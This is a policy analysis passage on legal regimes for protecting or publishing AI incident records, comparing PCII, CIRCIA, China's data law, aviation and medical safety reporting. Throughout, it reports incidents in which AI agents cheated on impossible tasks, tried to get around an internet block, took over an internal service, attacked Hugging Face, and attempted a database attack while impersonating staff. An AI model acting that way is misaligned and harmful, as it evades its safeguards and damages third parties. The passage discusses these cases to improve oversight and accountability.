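CISA proposed assessing two earlier candidates, space systems and the bioeconomy (industries based on biological materials and processes), but the president left both out of NSM-22. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, officials thought that space was already part of too many other sectors to be its own, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough. The report argues that AI is different because no existing agency manages its risks and its vulnerabilities have no parallel elsewhere. The claim about vulnerabilities is fairly persuasive, but the report also describes AI as deeply embedded in government, finance and energy, which is close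 to the officials' reason for rejecting space.

Each sector has a lead agency, formally its Sector Risk Management Agency, which assesses the sector's risks, passes information between companies and government, and helps during emergencies. Without one, nobody in government is responsible for this work. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) complains that no federal agency is responsible for data centres.

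A sector designated as critical infrastructure can get incident response help, security software and tailored threat intelligence, often free, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. It has few obligations in return, since designation alone does not create a licensing requirement or a general duty to open company files. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants designation to bring AI companies under the 2022 cyber incident reporting law, CIRCIA, and wants Congress to fund and direct work on security standards.

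The administration would also have to decide which agency leads. The report's co-author Jessica Maksimov told CyberScoop that CISA was the best choice because it already manages eight sectors and works across government. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicted a turf war, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have been more prominent in AI policy under President Trump. CISA is in a weak position to win one. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) found that the agency had been missing from public discussion of the Super Intelligence Force.

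GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has been moving away from broad sectors and wants to concentrate on "crown jewels", the particular systems whose disruption would do the most damage. ANCHOR-CI, a programme the Department of Homeland Security launched in July 2026, also lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. The government could therefore treat OpenAI or Anthropic as critical infrastructure without creating an AI sector.

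Critical infrastructure designation would apply to assets and services. A power station is critical because people lose electricity when it stops, but that doesn't make its maintenance log critical. Likewise, designating an AI developer's systems would not make its transcripts critical. Americans for Responsible Innovation includes "evaluation and alignment systems" in its proposed sector, but it does not ask the government to keep test results or incident records secret. Guarding the records themselves would require a law about information.

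### How one report would become protected information

The closest US law is the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002. Congress passed it because companies were reluctant to describe their weaknesses to an agency that might have to disclose them to anyone who asked. The Act created a category called protected critical infrastructure information, or PCII. Suppose OpenAI had used it in late July to send CISA a private analysis of why its staff had missed the message board.

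OpenAI would attach a statement that it was submitting the analysis voluntarily and expected protection under the Act, and would certify that the information was not customarily public. The analysis would have to concern the security of critical infrastructure, or of a system that such infrastructure depends on. Attacks, vulnerabilities and security tests can all qualify. OpenAI could argue that its agents had attacked part of the information technology sector, so it would not need to wait for AI to become its own sector. It would find it much harder to argue that a report about a chatbot giving someone bad medical advice qualified.

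CISA's PCII office would treat the analysis as protected as soon as it arrived, then check whether it met the conditions. If something was missing, the office would ask OpenAI for it and allow 30 days for a reply. If the analysis still didn't meet the conditions, it would lose its protection, and the office could return or destroy it.

If the analysis passed, the office would give it a tracking number and mark it with a warning against unauthorised release. Federal, state and local officials and their approved contractors could read it if they had completed the training and needed it to protect infrastructure. Congress could obtain it, and investigators could use it in a criminal case. The public could not get it through federal or state freedom of information laws. An official who knowingly leaked it could face up to a year in prison.

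Anthropic and Google would not be entitled to read the analysis either. CISA could use it to write a warning for other companies, but would have to protect OpenAI's identity and proprietary information. Removing OpenAI's name would do little to hide its identity in a case this well known.

Suppose a Hugging Face customer sued OpenAI. If OpenAI had submitted the analysis in good faith, neither the customer nor a government agency could use it directly in the civil case without OpenAI's written consent. The protection covers the submission but not the underlying facts, so the customer could still ask the court to order OpenAI to produce its original logs and emails.

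A California appeals court drew a similar distinction in *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2009). The county had refused to release its digital base map to a campaign group and had submitted the map to the Department of Homeland Security for protection under the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) program. The court ruled that the federal restrictions bind those who receive PCII, and that the county could not use them to withhold its own copy. By the same reasoning, a company cannot shield its own copy of a record by submitting it to the federal government.

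PCII also covers only information that companies submit to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA. A developer that follows the federal *Key Practices* guide and reports only to NIST or the NSA does not get this protection. Reports to the warning system that a Department of War official is now designing could also be left unprotected.

The submission must also be voluntary. A report does not qualify if the department has used a legal power to compel it. A developer could send CISA a copy of a report that California requires, and that copy might qualify, but California could still use the original under its own law. Ortega's 24-hour reports would be compulsory, so a legislature that adopted his regime and wanted candid reports would have to write a new legal protection for them.

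### The shields in two cybersecurity laws

Congress has already written such protections for cyber incident reports. CIRCIA will require victims to report a major cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, report a ransom payment within 24 hours, and preserve the relevant data. Courts may not admit the report, or drafts the company made solely to prepare it, as evidence or order the company to hand them over. Regulators generally may not base enforcement on information they obtained only through the report. A company that does not report until CISA subpoenas it risks losing some of this protection, because CISA may refer what it learns to a prosecutor or regulator.

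CISA proposed CIRCIA's detailed rules in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing them. Mascellino reports that the final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. For now, only civilian federal agencies must report incidents to CISA.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to exchange "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of an attacking server or a description of the flaw it exploits, with the government and one another. According to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*, the law exempts what companies share from freedom of information requests, limits their liability for sharing it, and preserves their legal privileges.

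Congress has repeatedly renewed this law late. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it in November. The next expiry date was 30 January 2026, and Congress renewed the law four days later. The latest extension ends on 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that about three dozen business groups want another ten years. A June draft of *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026) also has a section on renewing it. After the 2025 lapse, officials and executives warned that the government might be receiving less information, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They were voicing a concern, not reporting a measured decline, but a company's lawyers could reasonably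 hesitate to rely on a promise that may expire within days.

| | PCII (2002) | CIRCIA (2022) | Information sharing law (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What does it shield?** | Non-public information about the security of critical infrastructure | Reports of major cyber incidents and ransom payments | Threat indicators and defensive measures |
| **Are submissions voluntary?** | Yes | Mostly mandatory; voluntary reports also get the shield | Yes |
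| **Can the public request them?** | No | No | No |
| **Can a plaintiff use them?** | Not directly, without the company's consent | No, nor drafts made solely for the report | The law bars suits over the sharing itself |
| **Can a regulator use them?** | Only to protect infrastructure, apart from criminal cases | Generally not for enforcement | Not to regulate a company's lawful activities |
| **Status in early December 2026** | In force | Reporting duties await a final rule | In force until 11 December |

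CIRCIA offers the best model for compulsory AI reports, but AI companies could not use it as it stands. Its reporting duties fall on victims, so OpenAI would have had to report only what the agents did to its own systems, and only if the damage was serious enough. CIRCIA also excludes events that threaten a computer system without compromising it, so one agent's failed attempt on 8 May to get around its internet block would not count.

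The 2015 law would cover only parts of an AI incident report. Under it, OpenAI could have shared the software flaws its agents exploited and the addresses of the machines they used. Another developer would have benefited most from learning why impossible tasks encouraged the agents to cheat and why on-call staff let the test continue, but those explanations are hard to describe as threat indicators.

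### China's national core data

China has a legal category closer to "critical national data". Its Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, sorts data by the harm that misuse or leakage could cause. "Important data" needs extra protection. "National core data" ranks above it and concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Unlike a US infrastructure designation, this status attaches to the data itself, whoever holds it.

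AI records could qualify as core data under rules from China's industry ministry, in force since January 2023. The rules classify industrial and telecommunications data as core if a leak would seriously affect certain fields linked to national security, including AI. Much of the detailed classification is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the authorities treat any developer's failure logs this way.

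Under the ministry's rules, a company that wants to give core data to another organisation must assess the risks and submit the transfer for official review. It may need a separate security assessment before sending the data abroad. The Data Security Law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval. Breaking the core data rules in a way that endangers national security can bring a fine of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), the loss of a business licence, and criminal charges.

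These rules restrict where data may go and who may see it, but they do not require a developer to record or report an agent's near miss. If similar US rules had covered OpenAI's transcripts, they could have slowed the response in July. OpenAI might have needed official permission before comparing evidence with Hugging Face on 20 July, and again before letting METR read the transcripts. To guard the records without obstructing an emergency response, a government would have to let the companies involved share them with each other.

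### Would secrecy keep the lessons from those who need them?

Other developers run similar agents and can make the same mistakes. If an agency keeps a report of a new failure secret, those developers may learn about the failure only by repeating it. Outside researchers would lose even more, because they have no systems for the agency to protect and so no obvious claim to a warning. Their work matters because it can correct developers' mistakes. METR's researchers, for example, corrected both companies' first account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

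Supporters of guarding the records reply that an agency can share the lesson from an incident without sharing the record itself. In Ortega's example, someone uses a jailbreak to get past a model's safety filter and write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid operator. The developer notifies the agency, which warns the operator and later obtains the full log of the attacker's requests. The agency's analysts identify which parts of the requests defeated the filter and turn them into a set of tests. Every relevant developer must run those tests before releasing a model. The other companies fix the flaw, and potential attackers never see the original log.

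This would work well for a weakness that an agency can turn into a test, but less well for a failure of judgement inside a company, such as the decision to let an ExploitGym run continue after an alert. The agency would also need enough skilled analysts to notice which details mattered. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that CISA never replaced its chief AI officer after she left in 2025 and did not get early access to Anthropic's Mythos model when other agencies did.

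The industries Ortega takes as his models are less secretive than this position might suggest. His source for the 2024 containment fault is the nuclear company's own report to its regulator, which anyone can read online. The US nuclear regulator publishes many such reports but withholds detailed plans for defending plants against attack. A similar rule for AI would withhold working exploits and the details of a developer's defences but let people read about most failures. Supporters of national security protection could accept that without giving up their main concern, though they would have to abandon the idea that the whole record is sensitive because part of it is.

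### Would security status protect companies from accountability?

A company that has made an embarrassing mistake would have an incentive to call the evidence a security matter. Injured people might then be unable to prove their case, and voters could not judge whether the company or its regulators had been careless. The government might not object, because it is also a major customer, and officials who rely on a model may prefer not to publicize its failures. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that federal agencies use AI to review drug applications and that the military has used it for targeting in Iran.

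Defenders of this approach can point to the limits of existing protections. PCII does not hide a company's original documents from a court or protect the company from criminal investigation. CIRCIA's stronger rule covers the report and the drafts made solely for it, so a plaintiff can still obtain a log that the company would have kept anyway. Neither law stops Congress from asking questions.

Ortega's proposal offers another kind of accountability, since the agency could order changes without waiting for a lawsuit. He cites the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, after which the regulator stationed at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the aviation regulator required stronger cockpit doors. These examples show that a regulator with real powers can make an industry change. But both followed disasters that everyone knew about, and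 the regulators acted under intense public pressure, which an agency that learned privately of a near miss would not face.

The right to demand original documents also helps only people who know an incident happened. Hugging Face's customers knew because the company told them. If both companies had reported only to a security agency, the customers might never have thought to ask. Keeping an incident secret therefore threatens accountability more than keeping its technical details secret. A law could address this by requiring the agency to announce each serious incident and name the company, while withholding whatever an attacker could use. CIRCIA requires CISA to publish regular findings from the reports it receives, but only in aggregated and anonymous form.

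## The case for confidential safety reporting, as in aviation and medicine

An agency can warn people only about failures that someone has reported to it. Outsiders rarely see the small failures that precede a large one, and the people who do see them often made the mistakes themselves. Advocates of confidential safety reporting argue that these people and their employers will describe a failure candidly only if nobody can use the description against them. They want laws that protect the reports and ensure that the lessons are shared.

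### How candid records become evidence

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems, and expected companies and governments to build their own. Eight years later, most have not. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) attributes much of the companies' reluctance to product liability. Anyone who sues for damages has to prove harm, and in a US lawsuit each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery, so a plaintiff can obtain a company's frank account of a failure. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 similar suits awaited the result.

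Companies collect user complaints and bug reports, which McGregor calls "incident analogues", but they avoid describing them as records of harm. He advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. That could make one company's products safer, but it would do little for a competitor that never learns why the requirement exists.

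By 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all materials "relating in any way" to the Hugging Face break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Forkast reported that the demand covered safety policies and testing procedures, and that the attorneys general warned of sanctions if the company failed to keep them. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

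An allegation that something was foreseeable depends on what the company knew, or should have known, beforehand. OpenAI's own technical report, published in August, describes the warning signs that its staff saw and misread before the break-in. Few documents would be more useful to the state's case. Lawyers at other developers have probably noticed, and some may advise their engineers to write less down.

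Withholding safety information also carries legal risks. Fischer reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* that the state sued in 2026 and that its attorney general accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. The threat of litigation did not stop OpenAI from disclosing a good deal in its technical report, which it published three weeks after the attorneys general wrote. By then, though, the break-in was public and Hugging Face held much of the evidence.

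Two smaller organisations were candid with less pressure on them. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes how the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, where they attempted a database attack and impersonated its staff. Both organisations published accounts in November, although no regulator had required them to, and Trajectory's disclosed a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. But nobody had been harmed, so there was no obvious plaintiff, and Neely thinks each organisation was open partly because it knew the other would publish. Nobody outside OpenAI could have put that pressure on it over the failed attempt of 8 May to get around an internet block.

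A company that wants a confidential analysis today can have its lawyers commission one, but it will often lose legal privilege if it shows the analysis to outsiders. This encourages companies to keep their best explanations within the legal department. A reporting privilege would reverse that incentive by protecting the analyses that companies share.

### A pilot's report, step by step

The best-known model is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which was created after a plane crash. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators learned that another airline's crew had made the same mistake there six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.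 NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, asked NASA to run a reporting system because NASA had no part in enforcement or investigation. ASRS opened in April 1976.

Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official who holds a commercial pilot's licence, describes a typical case in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* He once clipped the corner of controlled airspace in California after another radio call drowned out part of the controller's instruction. The controller had told him to stay out, but he thought he had clearance. Nothing happened, but he had broken a rule, so he filed a report.

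A pilot in that position describes the event on a NASA form and submits it by post or online. An identification strip at the top of the form has the pilot's name and contact details. NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name still attached, and the pilot gets no protection. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out these rules and the steps that follow.

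If the report describes neither, an analyst can use the strip to contact the pilot with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the pilot and keeps no copy. Analysts remove everything else that could identify the pilot or anyone named in the report. The analysts are retired controllers, mechanics, and active or retired pilots, and NASA bars them from continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

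NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them. It prints excerpts from reports in a monthly newsletter and puts some reports in a database that anyone can search. The FAA's *Business Rules* puts that share at under 20 per cent.

The returned strip matters if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, for example from the controller. The FAA cannot use the pilot's report as evidence, but it can still investigate and find that the pilot broke the rules. It will then impose no fine or licence suspension if four conditions hold:

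- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot can prove that he or she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she became aware of it or should have.

The waiver is narrower than the word "immunity" suggests, because the violation can stay on the pilot's record and the waiver does not prevent private lawsuits. An AI incident reporting system with the same rules could have protected a report of the failed attempt on 8 May, but probably not one of the July break-in, which caused damage at another company and may have involved a crime. The ten-day filing limit would still have been useful. If OpenAI's responders had recognised the alert they traced on 27 June as reportable, they would have had until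 7 July to file, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

### Protection after an accident

Aviation accidents fall under separate rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation. Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is prevention, not apportioning blame or liability. States may not release certain records for purposes other than the investigation, including cockpit voice recordings, witness statements, and investigators' analysis and opinions. The exception is when a competent authority decides that the benefits of release outweigh the likely harm to the current investigation or future ones.

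The annex expects the investigating state to publish its findings in a final report. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) publishes its view of the probable cause of each accident it investigates, but federal law bars the use of the Board's report as evidence in a suit for damages. The investigators' factual reports, however, are admissible. Passengers' families can read the Board's full explanation, but must prove their case with the facts and their own experts.

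This arrangement allows publication but not use in court. It would suit an AI incident that is already public. An independent body could publish a frank explanation of why OpenAI's staff misread the message board, and California would have to establish the same point from other evidence.

### Mandatory reports with protection in the EU

ASRS depends on voluntary reports, whereas the EU's Regulation 376/2014 makes reporting compulsory and protects the people who report. The regulation covers near misses, because it defines an occurrence as any safety-related event that endangers someone or could do so if not corrected. *Aviation Safety Reporting in Support of Safety Intelligence* (2026), a paper by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), lists who must report. They include pilots, controllers, baggage loaders and people who design or maintain aircraft. Airlines, airports and manufacturers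 also have reporting duties.

An employee normally reports to the employer within 72 hours, and the employer has another 72 hours to tell the authority. If there is a safety risk, the employer must also analyse it and send the authority preliminary results within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months.

In return, the regulation restricts punishment. Employers may not penalise staff for what they report, and governments should not bring proceedings over inadvertent breaches they discover only through a report. National criminal law still applies, and the protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or a severe disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. European safety officials call this approach "just culture". Employees who distrust their employer can also report malpractice directly to EASA, under a pseudonym or anonymously.

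Under a rule of this kind, OpenAI would have reported the alert of 27 June to an authority by about 3 July. The rule would also have protected the on-call staff who advised against stopping the test, unless their advice was reckless. Much would still have depended on someone realising what the alert meant.

### The patient safety privilege

Medicine is a closer match for AI developers than aviation because hospitals, which are also institutions, usually do the reporting. Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act in 2005 to let hospitals study their errors without creating evidence for lawsuits against them. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a drug because two settings on a pump look alike. The medical record shows the dose, the time and the patient's reaction. The patient can obtain that record and use it in court.

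The hospital then interviews the staff and writes an analysis of why the nurse chose the wrong setting. It sends the analysis to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that a federal agency has certified and listed for this work. The analysis becomes "patient safety work product", which is privileged in federal and state proceedings. Plaintiffs cannot demand it, regulators generally cannot use it, and the public cannot get it through a freedom of information request. The safety organisation can compare it with reports from other hospitals and warn them all about the pump.

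The privilege has exceptions. A judge can release the analysis for a criminal trial after finding that it contains material evidence of a crime and that this evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere. A hospital cannot protect an original record by sending a copy to the safety organisation. The privilege also does not cover documents that the hospital must produce for some other purpose. Florida's Supreme Court relied on that limit in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), when it held that the federal Act did not shield incident reports required by state law. Florida's voters had given patients a constitutional right to such records in 2004.

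### Dividing one AI incident file

An agent's incident file can be much larger than a patient's chart. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) list what investigators may need after an attack on an agent, including its memory, permissions, tool calls and messages to other agents. They also warn that a slow compromise may go unnoticed for longer than the six months for which EU law requires certain logs to be kept. Privilege for the analysis does little good if the underlying records are gone, so an AI version of the medical rule would also need to require that logs be preserved.

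Suppose Congress had passed such a law before July, and OpenAI had sent its analysis to an approved safety body. The main documents from the Hugging Face case would then divide roughly like this:

| Document | Could a plaintiff obtain it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' transcripts and message-board files | Yes | Original records of what happened |
| The 27 June alert and the on-call staff's advice | Yes | Staff produced them in their ordinary work |
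| The test's prompt, settings and scoring code | Yes, perhaps under a court order protecting trade secrets | They existed before the incident |
| Notice to EU authorities | Probably | OpenAI wrote it for a regulator |
| Interviews with staff for the safety body | No | Part of the protected analysis |
| Root-cause analysis for the safety body | No | Written to find and share the lesson |
| Later tests of how often the model attacks infrastructure | Depends on their purpose | Protected if made only for the safety body, but not if also used to decide on a release |
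| OpenAI's and METR's published reports | Already public | Publication puts the lesson in everyone's hands |

For example, OpenAI later calculated that the monitoring system it had left off would have raised an alert in time. Under the split, a plaintiff could learn from the settings that the monitor was off, but could not obtain the calculation if OpenAI had given it only to the safety body. An expert could repeat the calculation, but would need access to the monitor and the transcripts, and a good deal of money.

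In aviation, Annex 13 protects cockpit voice recordings even though they are direct records of events, whereas the medical rule leaves original records available. An agent's transcript resembles a cockpit voice recording, but much of the reason for protecting those recordings is that pilots might speak less freely if strangers could listen to their last conversation. Agents have no comparable claim to protection. Their transcripts may contain customers' data or working exploits, but a court can deal with both by limiting who sees them. The medical rule therefore seems the better fit for transcripts.

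### Proposals for AI

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was an early proposal to combine mandatory reporting of specified incidents, voluntary reporting of others, and a channel for the public and journalists. An independent agency modelled on transport accident boards would investigate the most significant cases. At the time, the US had no significant legislative initiative for such a system.

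Three months later, the Federation of American Scientists published a simpler plan, *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), for a voluntary hub, probably at NIST, with a budget of $10–25 million a year. NIST would take the role NASA has in aviation because it sets standards and does not punish anyone. Contributors could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and those who let the hub share a redacted version of their report would get better access to other contributors' reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation also backed a voluntary hub in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025).

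One weakness of the plan is that its staff could share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, although they should take "steps" to minimise retribution against organisations that came forward. ASRS avoids this problem because the FAA promises not to ask NASA for protected reports, and NASA promises not to provide them. A company's lawyer would trust that promise more than an instruction to minimise retribution.

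In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries. They found that few systems pursued both learning and accountability, because the two aims call for opposite designs. Fewer people will report to a regulator that can fine them. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems, one for learning and another that can lead to audits.

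The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, has proposed a national database that would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and make reports of near misses voluntary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that such reports could invite litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that they could reduce a company's legal risk, because taking part and making improvements would be evidence of due diligence. Both can be right, because a report helps a company that acts on the warning and hurts one that ignores it. A company writing a report the morning after an incident therefore doesn't yet know which effect the report will have.

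GovAI goes furthest in adapting the model to events like July's. Its September 2026 brief, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
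5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Run trials of safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

Only the sixth offers companies anything in return. It would be a trial, so lawmakers could withdraw it if reports did not improve. The other six would limit what a company could gain by abusing it. For example, a developer could not use a safe harbour to avoid an independent investigation or a repair. The fourth would have helped Hugging Face identify its attacker sooner.

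The federal government has sent mixed signals about protecting companies that report AI incidents. McGregor points to H.R. 9333, a House bill introduced in June 2026 that would define types of AI incident and begin with voluntary federal reporting. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that in September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea that government should act as a "liability shield" for AI companies. The White House's Super Intelligence Force met on 12 November and discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software vendor Emergent, goes further and describes advice to federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies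 that report voluntarily. Even if that account is right, the advice would not bind private plaintiffs or states, and California sued OpenAI four days after the meeting.

### Companies are not pilots

A pilot who files a safety report with NASA is an individual protecting a licence and usually shares the danger with the passengers, whereas an AI developer is a company with lawyers, shareholders and a product to sell. Justin Philip Flores, commenting on Accascina's article, doubted that lawmakers or voters would give AI companies the limited immunity that persuades pilots to report.

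The waiver might not persuade companies to report. Losing a licence can end a pilot's career, but a large developer could easily afford the $1 million that California can seek per violation. Developers have far more to fear from private suits, which the aviation waiver does not cover. Legislators would have to offer companies more protection than pilots get to give them as strong an incentive.

Other parts of the bargain also change with size. A careful pilot can easily go five years without a violation, but a company running thousands of agents at once probably can't. A strict rule against repeat offenders would therefore soon exclude every large developer, while a lax one would protect a company that kept making the same mistake. Anonymity is also harder because there are only a handful of frontier developers. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026, more than half of them from airline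 and air taxi pilots, so any one person among them can be hard to identify.

Supporters can answer that aviation regulators already offer companies leniency in return for disclosure. Under an FAA disclosure programme, an airline normally avoids a fine if it reports its own inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it, stops the violation at once and makes a fix that the agency accepts. Gilbert (2023), in *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs*, notes that the protection from enforcement extends to issues reported under the agency's safety programmes generally. The FAA's *Expansion of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (2026) lets corporations set up confidential reporting as part of their safety management. In medicine, the patient safety privilege also protects organisations, because it covers analyses by hospitals, some of which are very large.

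The reporter could also be an individual. An engineer who saw an agent try to get around its internet block could report it without waiting for the legal department, and a rule like the EU's could protect that engineer from retaliation by the employer. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, found that many outside researchers either do not report the flaws they discover, partly because they lack legal protection, or tell only one developer when several are affected. They propose legal terms that developers could adopt to protect good-faith research, and a centre to send each report to every company concerned. These protections would harm injured people much less than a corporate privilege would, because they shield the person who found the problem and leave the company open to legal claims.

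Flores raised another difficulty that is harder to answer. Controllers and radar operators can see a plane enter the wrong airspace, so the pilot knows that someone else may report it. Nobody outside an AI company can watch its internal tests, so a company that keeps quiet has a good chance of never being found out. Accascina, writing about SAFE, an industry proposal for sharing findings, conceded the point but replied that a voluntary exchange would at least create a common record, which does not exist now. His own condition for SAFE was "reports confidential, lessons public".

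Regulators could make it riskier for developers to withhold reports by requiring them to keep logs and inspecting those logs. They could also make withholding reports cost money. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers could pay a deposit when they join a reporting framework and get it back in instalments as they take part in good faith. It separately recommends liability safe harbours if governments build the framework into regulation. A deposit gives a company a reason to keep filing reports, but officials would still need a way to tell whether those reports were candid.

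### What injured people could still prove

A privilege can protect a company at the expense of the people it harmed. Suppose a Hugging Face customer lost business because of the break-in and sued OpenAI. The best evidence of carelessness might be an interview in which an engineer admitted knowing what the message board was for. If the engineer said so only to the safety body, the customer could not use the interview.

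The customer's lawyers could still question the engineer under oath, because the privilege would cover the interview but not the engineer's memory. They could also demand the alert, the chat messages and the transcripts. Supporters add that the interview might never have taken place without the privilege, in which case the customer has lost nothing. This holds for admissions made only because of the promise of protection. But the customer does lose evidence if the privilege covers an analysis the company would have written anyway, as OpenAI did in August, and no court can reliably tell the two apart afterwards.

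The cost of analyzing the transcripts makes the loss worse. Even METR needed AI agents to get through them. A state attorney general might manage something similar, but a small business could not, so it would have no practical way to understand the facts even though it had a legal right to them.

Lawmakers could reduce that disadvantage by adopting the NTSB's practice of publishing factual reports. The safety body would keep its interviews and opinions privileged, but publish a chronology that any court could use, showing what the agents did, which alerts fired, who received them and which safeguards were off. A plaintiff would start from an agreed account of events and have to prove only that a careful company would have acted differently. Companies would be less supportive, because a chronology of OpenAI's six weeks of warnings would be damaging even without analysis.

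## The case for a public record

An official chronology would help people who already know that an AI system has harmed them. Supporters of a public record want the evidence to reach everyone, including people who do not yet know they are at risk. They believe anyone exposed to a danger they did not choose is entitled to know what the company behind it has learned about it. They also expect outsiders to notice things that the company and its regulator miss.

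The argument from entitlement holds that a company owes evidence about its risks to the people who bear them, much as a surgeon owes a patient an honest account of an operation's dangers. Hugging Face's customers had no say in OpenAI's decision to run ExploitGym with reduced safeguards, and they could not have known that its agents took over an internal service on 26 June. Publishing that episode at once might not have protected them, since nothing yet pointed to Hugging Face as a target, but on this view they were entitled to know about it anyway.

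### Who makes the argument

Some of the strongest statements of this case come from people who help outsiders report flaws. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) call independent researchers "the bedrock of AI safety and accountability" and credit them with finding jailbreaks, biased outputs and privacy leaks that internal teams miss. METR's work on the Hugging Face case offers some support, but METR relied on private transcripts, so its success is better evidence for giving capable outsiders access to the records than for making them public.

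Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) write in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments and the public have "very little information about how AI is used". They point out that civil society groups do most of the monitoring of AI in use, with little access to what companies know. They also warn that when governments have promised full confidentiality in other industries, commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety. They want governments to collect more information and give researchers access to some unpublished data, which would be less open than a public register.

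The AI Incident Database's maintainers care most about the reuse of incident data. In an August 2026 post, they argue that the value of this data "compounds when used to proactively prevent incident recurrence". A hospital buying an AI triage tool, for example, could check how similar tools had failed elsewhere.

Burnell and colleagues (2023) make a similar case for test results in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*. They ask researchers to publish a system's result on each test item as well as its average score, so that others can reanalyse the data. With only the average, a reader can't tell whether a model that solves a tenth of a set of hacking tasks is poor at hacking in general or solves every task of one kind.

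### Chemical safety studies

Other industries have had to publish safety data for decades. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collect companies' tests of their chemicals. The agency must normally keep trade secrets confidential, but section 14(b) removes that protection from health and safety studies. The Act defines these as any study of a chemical's effects on health or the environment, including the underlying data.

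The rule in the U.S. Code covers any chemical already on sale, as well as any chemical not yet on sale that the Act requires the company to test or notify the EPA about. If someone requests the study under the freedom of information law, the EPA cannot refuse on trade secret grounds. The only details that stay secret are those that would disclose how a company makes or processes the chemical, or the proportions of the ingredients in a mixture. People living near a factory can therefore learn that a solvent damaged rats' livers at a certain dose without the study revealing to competitors how to make it.

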